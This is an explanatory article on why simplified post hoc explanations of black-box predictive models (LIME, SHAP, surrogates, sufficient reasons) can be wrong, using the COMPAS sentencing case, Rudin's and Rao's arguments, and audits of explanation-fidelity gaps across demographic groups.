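# Why approximate explanations of black-box models are wrong for some cases, and whether such models can be used for high-stakes decisions

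## What is a black-box model, and what is an approximate explanation of one?

A black-box model is a predictive model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Courts, hospitals and lenders use such models in high-stakes decisions (those that can seriously harm someone), such as whether a defendant goes to prison, which patient gets treatment, or who gets a loan. Researchers have developed procedures that produce a simpler, approximate explanation of a black-box model after the model is built. People disagree about how far to rely on these explanations.

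A sentencing in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, illustrates what an explanation would be for. The state believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report before the judge included scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that US courts and prisons use to predict whether a person will offend again. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state supreme court's opinion on the appeal, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) writes that the judge told Loomis that COMPAS marked him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation and imposed six years of confinement and five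 of supervision. The judge also considered the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

Loomis could see part of why his scores were high. The report listed 21 questions about his record with the answers entered for him, such as twelve earlier arrests, and he could check those for mistakes. He could not see how COMPAS turned the answers into scores, which its developer, Northpointe, treats as a trade secret. An explanation could have been the formula with its weights, a list of the answers that raised his scores the most, or a statement of what would have lowered them. The formula would be the model itself, while the other two would be descriptions of the model that Loomis had no way to check.

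### Complex models and secret models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, final version 2019), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes black-box models that are too complex for people to understand from those that are secret. A deep neural network is the first kind. Even if its owner publishes every number in it, nobody can trace how the numbers combine. But people usually know what information goes into it, and anyone with a copy can run it on any case they like. A secret model may be quite simple, but outsiders may be unable to run it at all. Some models are both complex and secret, and disclosing them would remove only the secrecy.

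COMPAS is a black box mainly because it is secret, although Northpointe's manual for its users, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), describes much of it. Scores run from 1 to 10 and rank a person against a reference group of offenders. An 8 means a higher raw score than roughly 70% of the group, and Northpointe counts 8 to 10 as high. The company built the general scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. The manual also prints the formula for the violent scale, which multiplies five quantities (age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, history of noncompliance) by weights and adds up the results. But it gives every weight only as the letter "w", so a reader learns that a higher age lowers the score but not by how much.

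Outsiders cannot easily check even what the COMPAS documentation says about the formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested it against records from Broward County, Florida. If the score falls in a straight line with age, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, should also lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve. They concluded that COMPAS probably does not work as its documentation describes, but added that they could not verify their reconstruction without the formula.

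People also disagree about how simple COMPAS is. Rudin and colleagues call it complicated because its questionnaire collects up to 137 variables. The company, now called equivant, rejected that figure when other researchers used it. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that most of the 137 are used to assess a person's needs, and that the risk assessment "has six inputs only". If that is right, publishing COMPAS would probably be enough to let people understand it, and Rudin says the same based on the documentation.

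### Interpretable models

An interpretable model is one whose designers have restricted its form so that people can follow its actual computation. Rudin's example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for a rule list with the best balance of few errors and few rules. From the Broward County data it produced three rules for predicting arrest within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
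- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. A 22-year-old woman with two prior offences falls under the second rule, but with only one she would fall under none. She can work this out herself and can also see what the model leaves out, such as whether she has a job.

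Another form of interpretable model is a points score, in which each fact about a person adds or subtracts a small whole number and the total corresponds to a risk. One that Rudin reproduces adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, subtracts one for release at 40 or older, and adds points for prior arrests. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%. A third form is a sum of curves, one for each variable. People can follow a model in any of these forms, but the model can still be wrong.

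### How post hoc explanations work

A post hoc explanation is an account of a finished model produced by a separate procedure. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They write that a complex model needs an "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original. An explanation model fitted to copy the black box's outputs is usually called a surrogate.

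A global surrogate covers all inputs at once. To make one, an analyst runs the black box on a large set of cases, such as past loan applications, and records its outputs. The analyst then trains a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict those outputs. The training doesn't use data on whether the borrowers repaid, so the tree learns to match the black box's decisions even when they are wrong. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, name rule lists, short linear formulas and sums of curves as alternatives to the tree.

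A local surrogate gives up on the whole model and copies its behaviour near one input. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain its verdict on a single post, LIME goes through these steps:

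1. Treat the post as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. Make many altered copies, thousands if need be, by deleting words at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original post, by the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
5. Fit a linear model, which gives each word a number and adds the numbers up, so that it reproduces the recorded outputs as closely as possible, with near copies counting for more. Only a fixed number of words may have a number other than zero.

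Those few words and their numbers are the explanation. If B is the black box, E is the explanation and π(z) is the weight of a copy z, step 5 is to find the E that minimizes the sum of π(z) · (B(z) − E(z))². The classifier had sorted 94% of its test posts correctly, but LIME's output suggested that it did so for a poor reason, because it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

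SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), Lundberg and Lee's method, divides one prediction into shares that add up to it. It starts from the model's average prediction and measures how the expected prediction changes as each fact about the person becomes known. Suppose the average predicted risk is 30%, and it becomes 40% given only that the defendant is young, 50% given only the defendant's three prior offences, and 70% given both. If age comes first, age accounts for 10 points and the priors for 30. If the priors come first, each accounts for 20. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so age gets 15 points and the priors get 25, and 30 + 15 + 25 = 70. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three conditions: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing fact gets a share of zero, and a fact's share never falls when the model changes so that the fact contributes more. The proof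 assumes a rule for what the model would predict when some facts are unknown. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, the theorem does not specify that rule, and the choice of rule affects the shares. The shares add up to the prediction by construction, so the fact that they do is not evidence that they are informative.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For example, a rejected applicant might be told that they would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings. Several different changes may each reverse the same decision, and Rudin notes that the lender rarely knows which would be easiest for the applicant to make.

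All these procedures need the black box's outputs, and LIME needs them for altered inputs that no real person supplied. If the model is secret, outsiders may have only the scores on record. *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, used the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County.

### Fidelity, accuracy and faithfulness

Fidelity measures how often, or how closely, an explanation's outputs match the black box's outputs. Balagopalan and colleagues write it as an average over N cases:

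fidelity = (1/N) · Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

Here B(xᵢ) is the black box's output for case i, E(xᵢ) is the explanation's output for the same case, and L scores how well the two match. For yes-or-no predictions L can simply be 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. Take ten invented defendants, with 1 for rearrest and 0 for none:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
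| Black box B(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation E(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows agree on eight of the ten cases, so fidelity is 0.8. Cases 4 and 5 belong to the disagreement set, which contains all inputs on which the explanation and the black box give different outputs. This set also includes every possible defendant, not yet tested, on whom the two would differ.

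An average can hide where the disagreements are. Suppose cases 1 to 5 are the defendants under 25. They form a subgroup, which is a set of cases that fit a description. Fidelity is 0.6 for them and 1.0 for everyone else. This difference is called a fidelity gap. The gap is 0.4 between the two subgroups, or 0.2 between the younger defendants and the overall average of 0.8.

None of this used the bottom row of the table, which is needed to measure accuracy, or how often a prediction is right about the world. The black box is right seven times in ten. The explanation happens to be right nine times in ten, because it is correct in both cases where it differs from the black box. That would make it a better predictor, but it would still misdescribe the black box in those two cases. In case 3 both are wrong, but the case still counts as a success for fidelity because they agree.

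High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that an explanation correctly reports which inputs the black box uses. An explanation that does so is called faithful, though many authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could match the model's outputs fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". A judge who took that rule as the model's reasoning would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

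Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores and found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk prediction for crime of any kind, after adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and sex. ProPublica also reported that race is not among the 137 questions. Rudin and colleagues replied that the reporters had assumed the wrong form for the effect of age, and that the scores need not depend on race except through age and criminal history. Neither side can prove its case without the formula. ProPublica's better-known result is that, among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants had a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. This result concerns accuracy because it compares scores with outcomes, so it holds regardless of which inputs COMPAS uses.

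### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched it completely would be the same model in readable form, making the black box unnecessary. People cannot know for certain whether a given explanation is wrong, so they cannot trust it or use it as a reason to trust the black box. Rudin therefore recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and expects them to be about as accurate in most such settings.

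## Why must a simpler explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin's argument that explanations "must be wrong" has five steps:

1. An explanation that matched the black box on every input would equal it, so people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. An explanation that people still need alongside the black box therefore differs from it on some inputs.
3. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.
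4. People cannot know for certain whether the explanation is correct, so they cannot trust it.
5. People who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the black box either.

Steps 1 and 2 are logic, step 3 is arithmetic, and steps 4 and 5 are judgements about trust.

### How strong the steps are

This argument depends on people keeping the black box because they need its predictions, but they may keep it for other reasons, such as protecting a trade secret. According to Rudin, people could follow the COMPAS formula if Northpointe published it. If she is right, an exact and readable explanation of COMPAS exists, but courts use the secret version. The argument applies to models that are too complex to follow, not to models that are merely secret.

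Steps 1 and 2 also don't show how often the explanation is wrong. They would hold even if the explanation and the model disagreed on only one of billions of possible inputs. The 90% in step 3 is only an example. Real explanations may be right more or less often than that, and less often for one group of people than for another.

Whether 90% is good enough depends on the stakes. A doctor may rely on a test that is wrong one time in ten if a mistake does little harm and a second test can catch it. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, set a stricter standard for high-stakes decisions, where "even one false negative or one false positive could be too many". No predictive model meets that standard, including an interpretable one, so the standard is not a reason to choose one kind over another. Step 4 is also disputable because physicists learn a lot from idealizations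 they know are false, such as frictionless surfaces.

Step 5 works only for someone who trusted the black box solely because of the explanation. Someone who has seen the model do well on thousands of past cases still has that reason to trust it, because a false explanation is not evidence that the model predicts badly.

Rudin and Carlson also give a milder version of the argument, in which people lose trust if the explanation differs from the black box "often enough", which makes trust a matter of degree. They add that explanations can still be useful, for example by revealing that a neural network misclassified an object because it relied on a different part of the image. A rough explanation can be enough for this, because people can directly test for a fault it suggests. It is much harder to use a rough explanation to show that a model has no faults.

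### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a formal version of the first two steps. Instead of asking whether people still need the black box, Rao asks whether the explanation is simpler than the black box, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that computes it for every input. For an explanation E, this is

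K(E) = min { |p| : U(p, x) = E(x) for all x }

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it, and |p| is the program's length.

A questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so a model that outputs 0 or 1 for each set can be written as a table of 1,048,576 bits. If the model outputs 1 exactly when the number of yes answers is even, a one-line program can replace the table, and K is tiny. If someone filled in the table by tossing coins, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the table, because there are too few short programs. Only 2^(k+1) − 1 programs have k bits or fewer, so fewer than one in a thousand of all possible tables have a program more than ten bits shorter than the table.

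The choice of programming language has little effect on K. A program written in one language will run in another if it includes a translator, so switching languages changes K by at most the length of the translator.

Rao's complexity gap theorem says that if K(E) < K(B) − c, where B is the black box and c is a constant that depends only on the computer, then E(x) ≠ B(x) for at least one input x. The proof is by contradiction:

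1. Suppose that E is simpler than B by more than c, but that E(x) = B(x) for every x.
2. Then E and B are the same function.
3. The shortest program for E, which has K(E) bits, therefore also computes B.
4. So the shortest program for B has at most K(E) bits, which means K(B) ≤ K(E).
5. This contradicts the assumption that K(E) is smaller than K(B) − c, so E and B must differ somewhere.

The theorem is little more than the observation that a function has only one shortest length. But it improves on Rudin's version in one way, because it applies regardless of why people keep the black box.

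Rao also shows that a simpler explanation's largest error must be at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If the model answers yes or no, the explanation must give the opposite answer at least once. If the model gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10, the explanation must be off by at least one point somewhere. For a probability that can take any value, the minimum is zero, so the theorem would allow an explanation that is never off by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

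For models whose output changes smoothly, Rao gives a method that always produces an explanation that close. It cuts the range of each input into equal slices and lists one output for each cell of the resulting grid. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, the outputs for two sets of input values never differ by more than the distance between those sets, and the explanation has to stay within 0.1 of the model. With two inputs, 8 slices each are enough, which makes 64 cells. With ten inputs, the method needs 16 slices each, or about 1.1 trillion cells. These counts are upper limits, and a much shorter explanation is sometimes possible. For example, a model that averages its ten inputs is just as smooth, and one line describes it exactly.

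### What the theorem leaves open

Kolmogorov complexity measures the function a model computes, not the size of the file that stores it. If a trained neural network with a hundred million weights outputs yes exactly when a person has more than three prior offences, that one-line rule explains the network perfectly. Rao proves that any function of complexity C has an exact explanation of complexity C, which is its own shortest program. The number of weights in a network therefore gives only an upper limit on its complexity. Finding a short program for a network shows that it is simple, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is complex, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. For a real black box, it may be impossible to show that the theorem rules out a short exact explanation.

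The theorem is also a worst-case result. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some possible input, but that input may never occur. For example, a model could follow the three CORELS rules for everyone up to the age of 120 and, for ages from 121 to a million, look up its output in a long table of coin tosses. The three rules are far simpler than this model, but they match it for every real defendant, so their average error on real defendants is zero.

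Rao claims in a lemma that any simpler explanation must also have an average error above zero, but the proof fails when some inputs never occur. Rao supposes that a simpler model agrees with the original on all the inputs that do occur, and argues that the original would then have a description shorter than its shortest one. But that description would also have to list what the original does on the remaining inputs, and the list could make it no shorter. This gives users of a real model little reassurance, because they rarely know which inputs will never occur. For example, a hospital that buys new X-ray equipment will give its model images unlike any it has had before.

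For some functions, a large average error is unavoidable. The calculation in Rao's proof shows that if a function is filled in at random, like the coin-toss table, an explanation shorter than about 18% of the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. For the 20-question model, that limit is 24 kilobytes, or around 4,000 words of plain text, so a one-page explanation of a random model would almost certainly be this inaccurate. Rao makes the claim for nearly any explanation shorter than the table, which is too strong. An explanation that copied 60% of the table and answered 0 for everything else would be wrong on only about 20% of inputs. Models trained on real data pick up patterns and are not filled in at random, so their explanations can do better. How much better depends on the model, and the theorem does not help to predict it.

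Finally, Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as the least mental effort needed to understand a function, but a short program may not be easy to understand. An encryption program can be short and still scramble its input so thoroughly that no reader could guess the output. Anyone can use a table of insurance rates for 40,000 postcodes, even though it is long. An exact explanation can also be longer than the model but easier to read, just as comments make a program longer but easier to read, and Rao's theorem does not rule out such explanations.

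### Explanations that claim less

Rudin and Rao both define an explanation as a second model, which gives an output for every input. The explanation is wrong if it disagrees with the original model on even one input. But people can also make true statements about a model that cover only some of its inputs.

One of Rudin's own examples shows how. A credit model denies a loan if at least one of these conditions holds:

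- The applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad account.
- The applicant has at least four bad accounts.
- The applicant has a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts.

If an applicant meets the third condition, the lender can truthfully say that this is why the model denied the loan, whatever else is in the applicant's file and even if the model had hundreds of other conditions. Rudin presents this as an advantage of a certain kind of interpretable model, but a statement of the same form can be true of a black box.

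Researchers call such a statement a sufficient reason, or an abductive explanation. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define it as a set S of the input's features such that

B(x′) = B(x) for every allowed input x′ that has the same values as x on S.

A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any one feature from S would break the guarantee. The usual way to find a minimal one is to start with all the features and try to remove them one at a time. Take an applicant with a short history, two bad accounts, a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts. The search could go like this:

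1. Let the length of the history vary. The third condition still holds and the model still denies the loan, so remove the history from S.
2. Let the number of bad accounts vary too. The model still denies the loan, so remove it.
3. Let the recent late payment vary too. Someone with no recent late payment, a long history and no bad accounts would get the loan, so keep the late payment in S.
4. Let the share of late accounts vary instead. Someone with a low share, a long history and no bad accounts would get the loan, so keep it.

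The search shows that a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts together guarantee a denial, whatever the other features are. This is exactly true of the model. But if the search had started with those two features, it would have removed both and ended with an equally true and equally short reason, the short history and the two bad accounts. An applicant who hears only the first reason might clear up the late payments, apply again, and be denied for the second.

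The example also shows why the search has to test features together. Removing either the history or the late payment alone is safe, but removing both is not. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, because of such cases, it is unsound to remove a batch of features just because each one passed its own test.

### What a guarantee costs

A sufficient reason can be very long, even when one line explains the whole model exactly. In the model that outputs 1 for an even number of yes answers, changing any one answer reverses the output, so every sufficient reason has to list all 20 answers.

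Sufficient reasons also take a lot of computation. If 20 yes-or-no features are free to vary, a direct check has to run the model on about a million inputs, and each additional feature doubles that number. Programs that check neural networks avoid this by calculating ranges of possible values. Bassan and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy network that has three inputs and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46, so the network chooses class 2. In the example, the second and third inputs then stay at 1 while the first can take any value from 0 to 1. One unit inside the network adds twice the first input, twice the second and once the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying ranges like this through to the output gives class 1 a score between 15 and 22 and class 2 a score between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second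 and third inputs are a sufficient reason. They are not a minimal one, because the third input is enough by itself.

This method may be inconclusive when the final ranges overlap, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones. Many networks can be checked exactly, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the networks grow. Bassan and colleagues speed up the search by merging similar units to make a smaller network. Its output ranges always contain the original's outputs, so any reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If checking the smaller network doesn't give an answer, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again.

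They compared their method with Anchors, a much faster one that looks for sufficient reasons by trying random samples. The averages over 100 images were:

| Images | Time with proof | Time with Anchors | Anchors results that were truly sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 minutes | 0.56 seconds | 25% |
| Animals and vehicles | 20 minutes | 1.17 seconds | 3% |
| Traffic signs | 2 hours 51 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 17% |

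SIS, another sampling method, did no better, with 22%, 0% and 6%. Anchors is meant to find only reasons that are nearly sufficient, so these failures don't contradict its purpose. But a user who took its results as guarantees would have been wrong at least three times out of four. An explanation with a weaker claim can be entirely true, but the quick methods mostly don't find one that is.

Even the proved reasons are guaranteed to hold only for small changes to the rest of the image. On a scale where pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, each remaining pixel can change by at most 0.01 for digits and traffic signs, and by only 0.001 for animals and vehicles. Allowing larger changes requires reasons with more pixels. When Bassan and colleagues raised the limit for digits from 0.007 to 0.012, the average reason grew from 59 pixels to 219, out of 784. A reason that held for every possible change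 would probably have to include most of the image.

Boumazouza and colleagues extended the method to a somewhat deeper image network, with five convolutional layers, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. Their program, FAME, uses calculated ranges to test many pixels at once, then recalculates tighter ranges and repeats. The first round ruled out only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, but the repeated rounds ruled out 476. The remaining pixels, nearly 550, form a reason that holds as long as each of the others changes by at most 2/255. The guarantee is sound, but some pixels in the reason may be unnecessary, because FAME keeps any pixel that it can't prove irrelevant. This network is still tiny compared with the largest models in use.

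Proofs are more feasible for the models that score loan applicants or defendants, which may have a few dozen inputs instead of a thousand pixels. Researchers have efficient methods for decision trees and linear models, but random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, are hard in the worst case, as neural networks are. All these proofs require access to the inside of the model, so only the company could produce them for a secret model. Boumazouza and colleagues note that when researchers compute sufficient reasons from a surrogate, as some have, the guarantee may not hold for the original model.

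So an explanation doesn't have to be wrong, but it can also be correct just because it contains very little information. Rudin makes this complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on. In one case, the map for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a transverse flute. Both maps may be accurate about which parts of the picture the network uses, but they don't show how it uses them.

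### Matching outputs without matching reasons

Rudin's second objection, about faithfulness, applies even to an explanation that matches the black box in every recorded case. Suppose a black box scores defendants by age alone, giving a 9 at age 20 and a 3 at ages 30 and 40. An analyst fits a surrogate to the recorded scores and gets the formula 12 − 0.3 × age, plus 3 for members of group A.

| Group | Age | Black box | Surrogate |
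|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 12 − 6 + 3 = 9 |
| A | 40 | 3 | 12 − 12 + 3 = 3 |
| B | 30 | 3 | 12 − 9 = 3 |

If everyone in the records is one of these three types, fidelity on the records is 100%. But the surrogate adds three points for belonging to group A, and the black box doesn't use the group at all. This happens because the surrogate fits a straight line to age, while the real effect of age is a curve. The two groups have different ages, so the group term compensates for the gap between the line and the curve. A member of group A aged 30 would expose the error, because the black box would give that person a 3 and the surrogate a 6, but the records contain no such person.

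Rudin and Carlson argue that ProPublica made this mistake when it concluded that COMPAS scores depend on race. They report that machine-learning methods show no evidence for that conclusion once analysts subtract the nonlinear effect of age from the scores.

This reply weakens ProPublica's case, but a lack of evidence for an effect does not show that there is none. Rudin calls it only "entirely possible" that age and criminal history account for the whole link with race. The questionnaire does not ask about race, so any further dependence on race would have to come through other answers, such as those about work or education.

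Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The new name would discourage people from reading a surrogate as the model's reasoning, but it would not correct a surrogate that has the wrong form. The formula in the example above would be false even as a summary, because it implies that members of group A score three points higher than members of group B of the same age.

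A minimal sufficient reason avoids this error if its guarantee covers every combination of features. When a model does not use a feature, changing it never changes the output, so the search always removes it. In the example, the reason for each score would be the person's age, never the group. A guarantee that covers only the combinations in the records does not prevent the error. Everyone recorded in group B is 30 and scores 3, so being in group B would count as a sufficient reason for that score. To rule that out, someone has to inspect the black box or run it on a person who is not in the records, such as a 20-year-old in group B. ProPublica had only the recorded scores, so it could not do this with COMPAS.

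## When do the errors fall on one group of people?

The more serious claim, that an explanation fails much more often for an identifiable group such as women or black defendants, needs evidence. It does not follow from the fact that the explanation makes errors. A simpler explanation that gives an output for every input must differ from the black box on some of them, and if any of those inputs describe real people, the errors trivially fall on some set of people. Nor does it follow from finding a group with fidelity no better than average, because any division into groups contains at least one.

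### How far a group can fall below the average

Suppose an explanation disagrees with the black box on a share e of all cases, and a group makes up a share p of the cases. The group does worst if it contains as many of the disagreements as possible, so its own disagreement rate can be as high as

min(1, e/p)

An explanation with high average fidelity can still have low fidelity for a small group. For example, an explanation with 90% fidelity makes 100 errors on 1,000 loan applicants. If 60 of those errors fall on a group of 100 applicants, fidelity is only 40% for that group and about 96% for the other 900. If all 100 errors fell on the group, its fidelity would be zero. Larger groups are less exposed, since a group of 500 would still have 80% fidelity if all 100 errors fell on it.

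Fidelity also varies more by chance in small groups. If the 100 errors fell at random, a group of 100 applicants would usually have between 4 and 16 of them, so its fidelity could easily be 85% or 95%. Chance could therefore explain a gap of five points in such a group, but not one of 50.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, show how a gap in explanation quality between groups could harm one of them. In their example, a diagnostic model is equally bad for men and women because it relies on irrelevant facts, such as the name of the hospital. The explanations for male patients correctly reveal this, so doctors ignore the model and use their own judgement. The explanations for female patients wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women than men.

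Fidelity depends on which inputs the analyst averages over, and as *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out, these need not be the inputs used to fit the surrogate. Averaging over each group separately can produce several fidelity gaps at once. Balagopalan and colleagues summarize them with two figures, where F is the overall fidelity and Fⱼ is the fidelity for group j:

- The maximum gap from average is the largest value of F − Fⱼ over all groups.
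- The mean gap between groups is the average of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all pairs of groups.

For the loan applicants, the first is 50 points and the second is about 56.

### What an audit of matching outputs found

Balagopalan and colleagues and Dai and colleagues published the first large audits of such gaps at about the same time. The first team measured how well explanations matched outputs, using four datasets:

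| Data | People | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 48,842 | Earns over $50,000 | 2, by sex |
| Law school | 20,427 | Passes the bar exam | 5, by race |
| Intensive care | 21,139 | Dies in the unit | 2, by sex |
| Recidivism | 6,150 | Reoffends | 2, by race |

For each dataset they trained two black boxes, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. When the groups were based on sex or race, none of the models received that attribute as an input. The team explained each black box with LIME, SHAP, a sum of curves and a small decision tree, and compared each explanation's outputs with the black box's on people neither model had seen in training. They checked each LIME explanation only for the person it was about, where a local surrogate should match the black box most closely.

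They report several measures of fidelity. Accuracy is the share of people for whom the explanation and the black box fall on the same side of a 50% threshold. AUROC ignores the threshold and measures ranking. It is the chance that the explanation gives a higher score to a random person for whom the black box predicts yes than to a random person for whom it predicts no. The results for LIME, in percentage points, were:

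| Data | Black box | Mean gap between groups (accuracy) | Worst group below average (accuracy) | Mean gap between groups (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Adult | Neural network | 20.6 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Law school | Logistic regression | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Law school | Neural network | 12.2 | 21.4 | 6.6 |
| Intensive care | Logistic regression | 1.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
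| Intensive care | Neural network | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Recidivism | Neural network | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Two of the eight rows show large gaps in accuracy, both for neural networks, and most of the other gaps are close to zero. The size of the gap depends heavily on the metric. Balagopalan and colleagues write in their introduction that gaps between subgroups reach 7%, which fits the AUROC column, but the accuracy gap between men and women in the Adult data is almost three times that. The two metrics can differ when an explanation ranks people correctly but sets their scores too high or too low, which puts many of them on the wrong side of the threshold.

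The global surrogates had smaller accuracy gaps. On the law-school data with a neural network, accuracy for the worst-served racial group was 13.5 points below average with the sum of curves and 11.5 points below with the tree. On the other three datasets, no group was more than 1.5 points below average. But on the intensive-care data, a tree that imitated the logistic regression had an AUROC gap of 8.1 points between the sexes, even though its accuracy gap was only 1.2 points. The logistic regression predicted survival for 96% of patients, so the tree could match nearly all of its predictions and still rank the patients differently.

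The law-school results also depend on how the team trained the network. About 95% of the students passed the bar, so the team repeated the records of those who failed until the two outcomes were equally common. When they skipped this step, LIME's mean accuracy gap fell from 12.2 points to 2.9, while the tree's AUROC gap rose from 5.8 points to 21.7. The size of a gap measured for one black box and one explanation method may therefore not carry over to another model trained on the same records.

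The group with the lowest fidelity was often the majority. This was true in seven of the 16 combinations of dataset, black box and global surrogate. In six it was the smallest group, and in three it was a racial group of intermediate size. In the Adult data, LIME's large gap seems to reflect lower fidelity for men. When there are only two groups, the lower-fidelity group's distance from the average equals the gap between the groups times the other group's share of the people. Here the distance was 6.9 and the gap was 20.6, so the other group made up about a third of the people and the lower-fidelity group about two thirds, as men do in that dataset.

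### Why SHAP showed no gap

SHAP had no fidelity gap between groups in any test. The amounts it assigns to the features always add up to the black box's prediction, so its fidelity is 100% for every group, and checking whether outputs match is the wrong way to test it.

SHAP's gaps also stopped being zero when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to some of the features, which people often do to keep an explanation readable. LIME's gaps grew as its explanations got shorter, while those of the global surrogates rose and fell. This is probably because each omitted feature matters more for some people than for others. If an explanation of a medical model leaves out a blood test that varies mainly among women, it loses more accuracy for women. The most readable explanations may therefore have the largest differences in accuracy between groups.

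Dai and colleagues used a test that SHAP can fail. They held fixed the five features that an explanation ranked highest for a person, made small random changes to all the others, and measured how much the black box's prediction changed. A large change meant the explanation had missed something important. They call this a kind of fidelity, but it is closer to a test of faithfulness. They tested six explanation methods on two black boxes and three datasets, comparing men with women in two datasets and racial groups in the third. The difference between groups was statistically significant in 11 of the 36 combinations, seven of which used a neural network. SHAP accounted for three of the 11, more than any other method. An explanation can evidently give shares that add up to the right total and still pick the wrong features more often for one group.

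They also tested whether explanations stayed the same when the input changed slightly, whether repeated runs agreed, and how many features each explanation used. Across all measures, 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% level, so some of the gaps are probably real, but most comparisons showed no clear difference.

### Audits since 2022

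Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, found significant gaps far more often. They applied six explanation methods to five language models and compared the faithfulness, stability and complexity of the explanations for texts about men and women. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a significant gap, and in 54.8% the gap was at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call small. The gaps persisted when the team trained two models from scratch on pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she", so biased training data can't be the whole cause.

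These figures overstate the problem for ordinary decisions. In two of the four datasets, the model's task was to identify the gender in the sentence, so a method that explains one answer better than the other would also produce a gender gap. The COMPAS data, which the team converted to text, are closer to a real use. On these data, gaps were significant in 63% of runs under two measures of faithfulness that delete words, and in fewer than 40% under two that only partly mask them.

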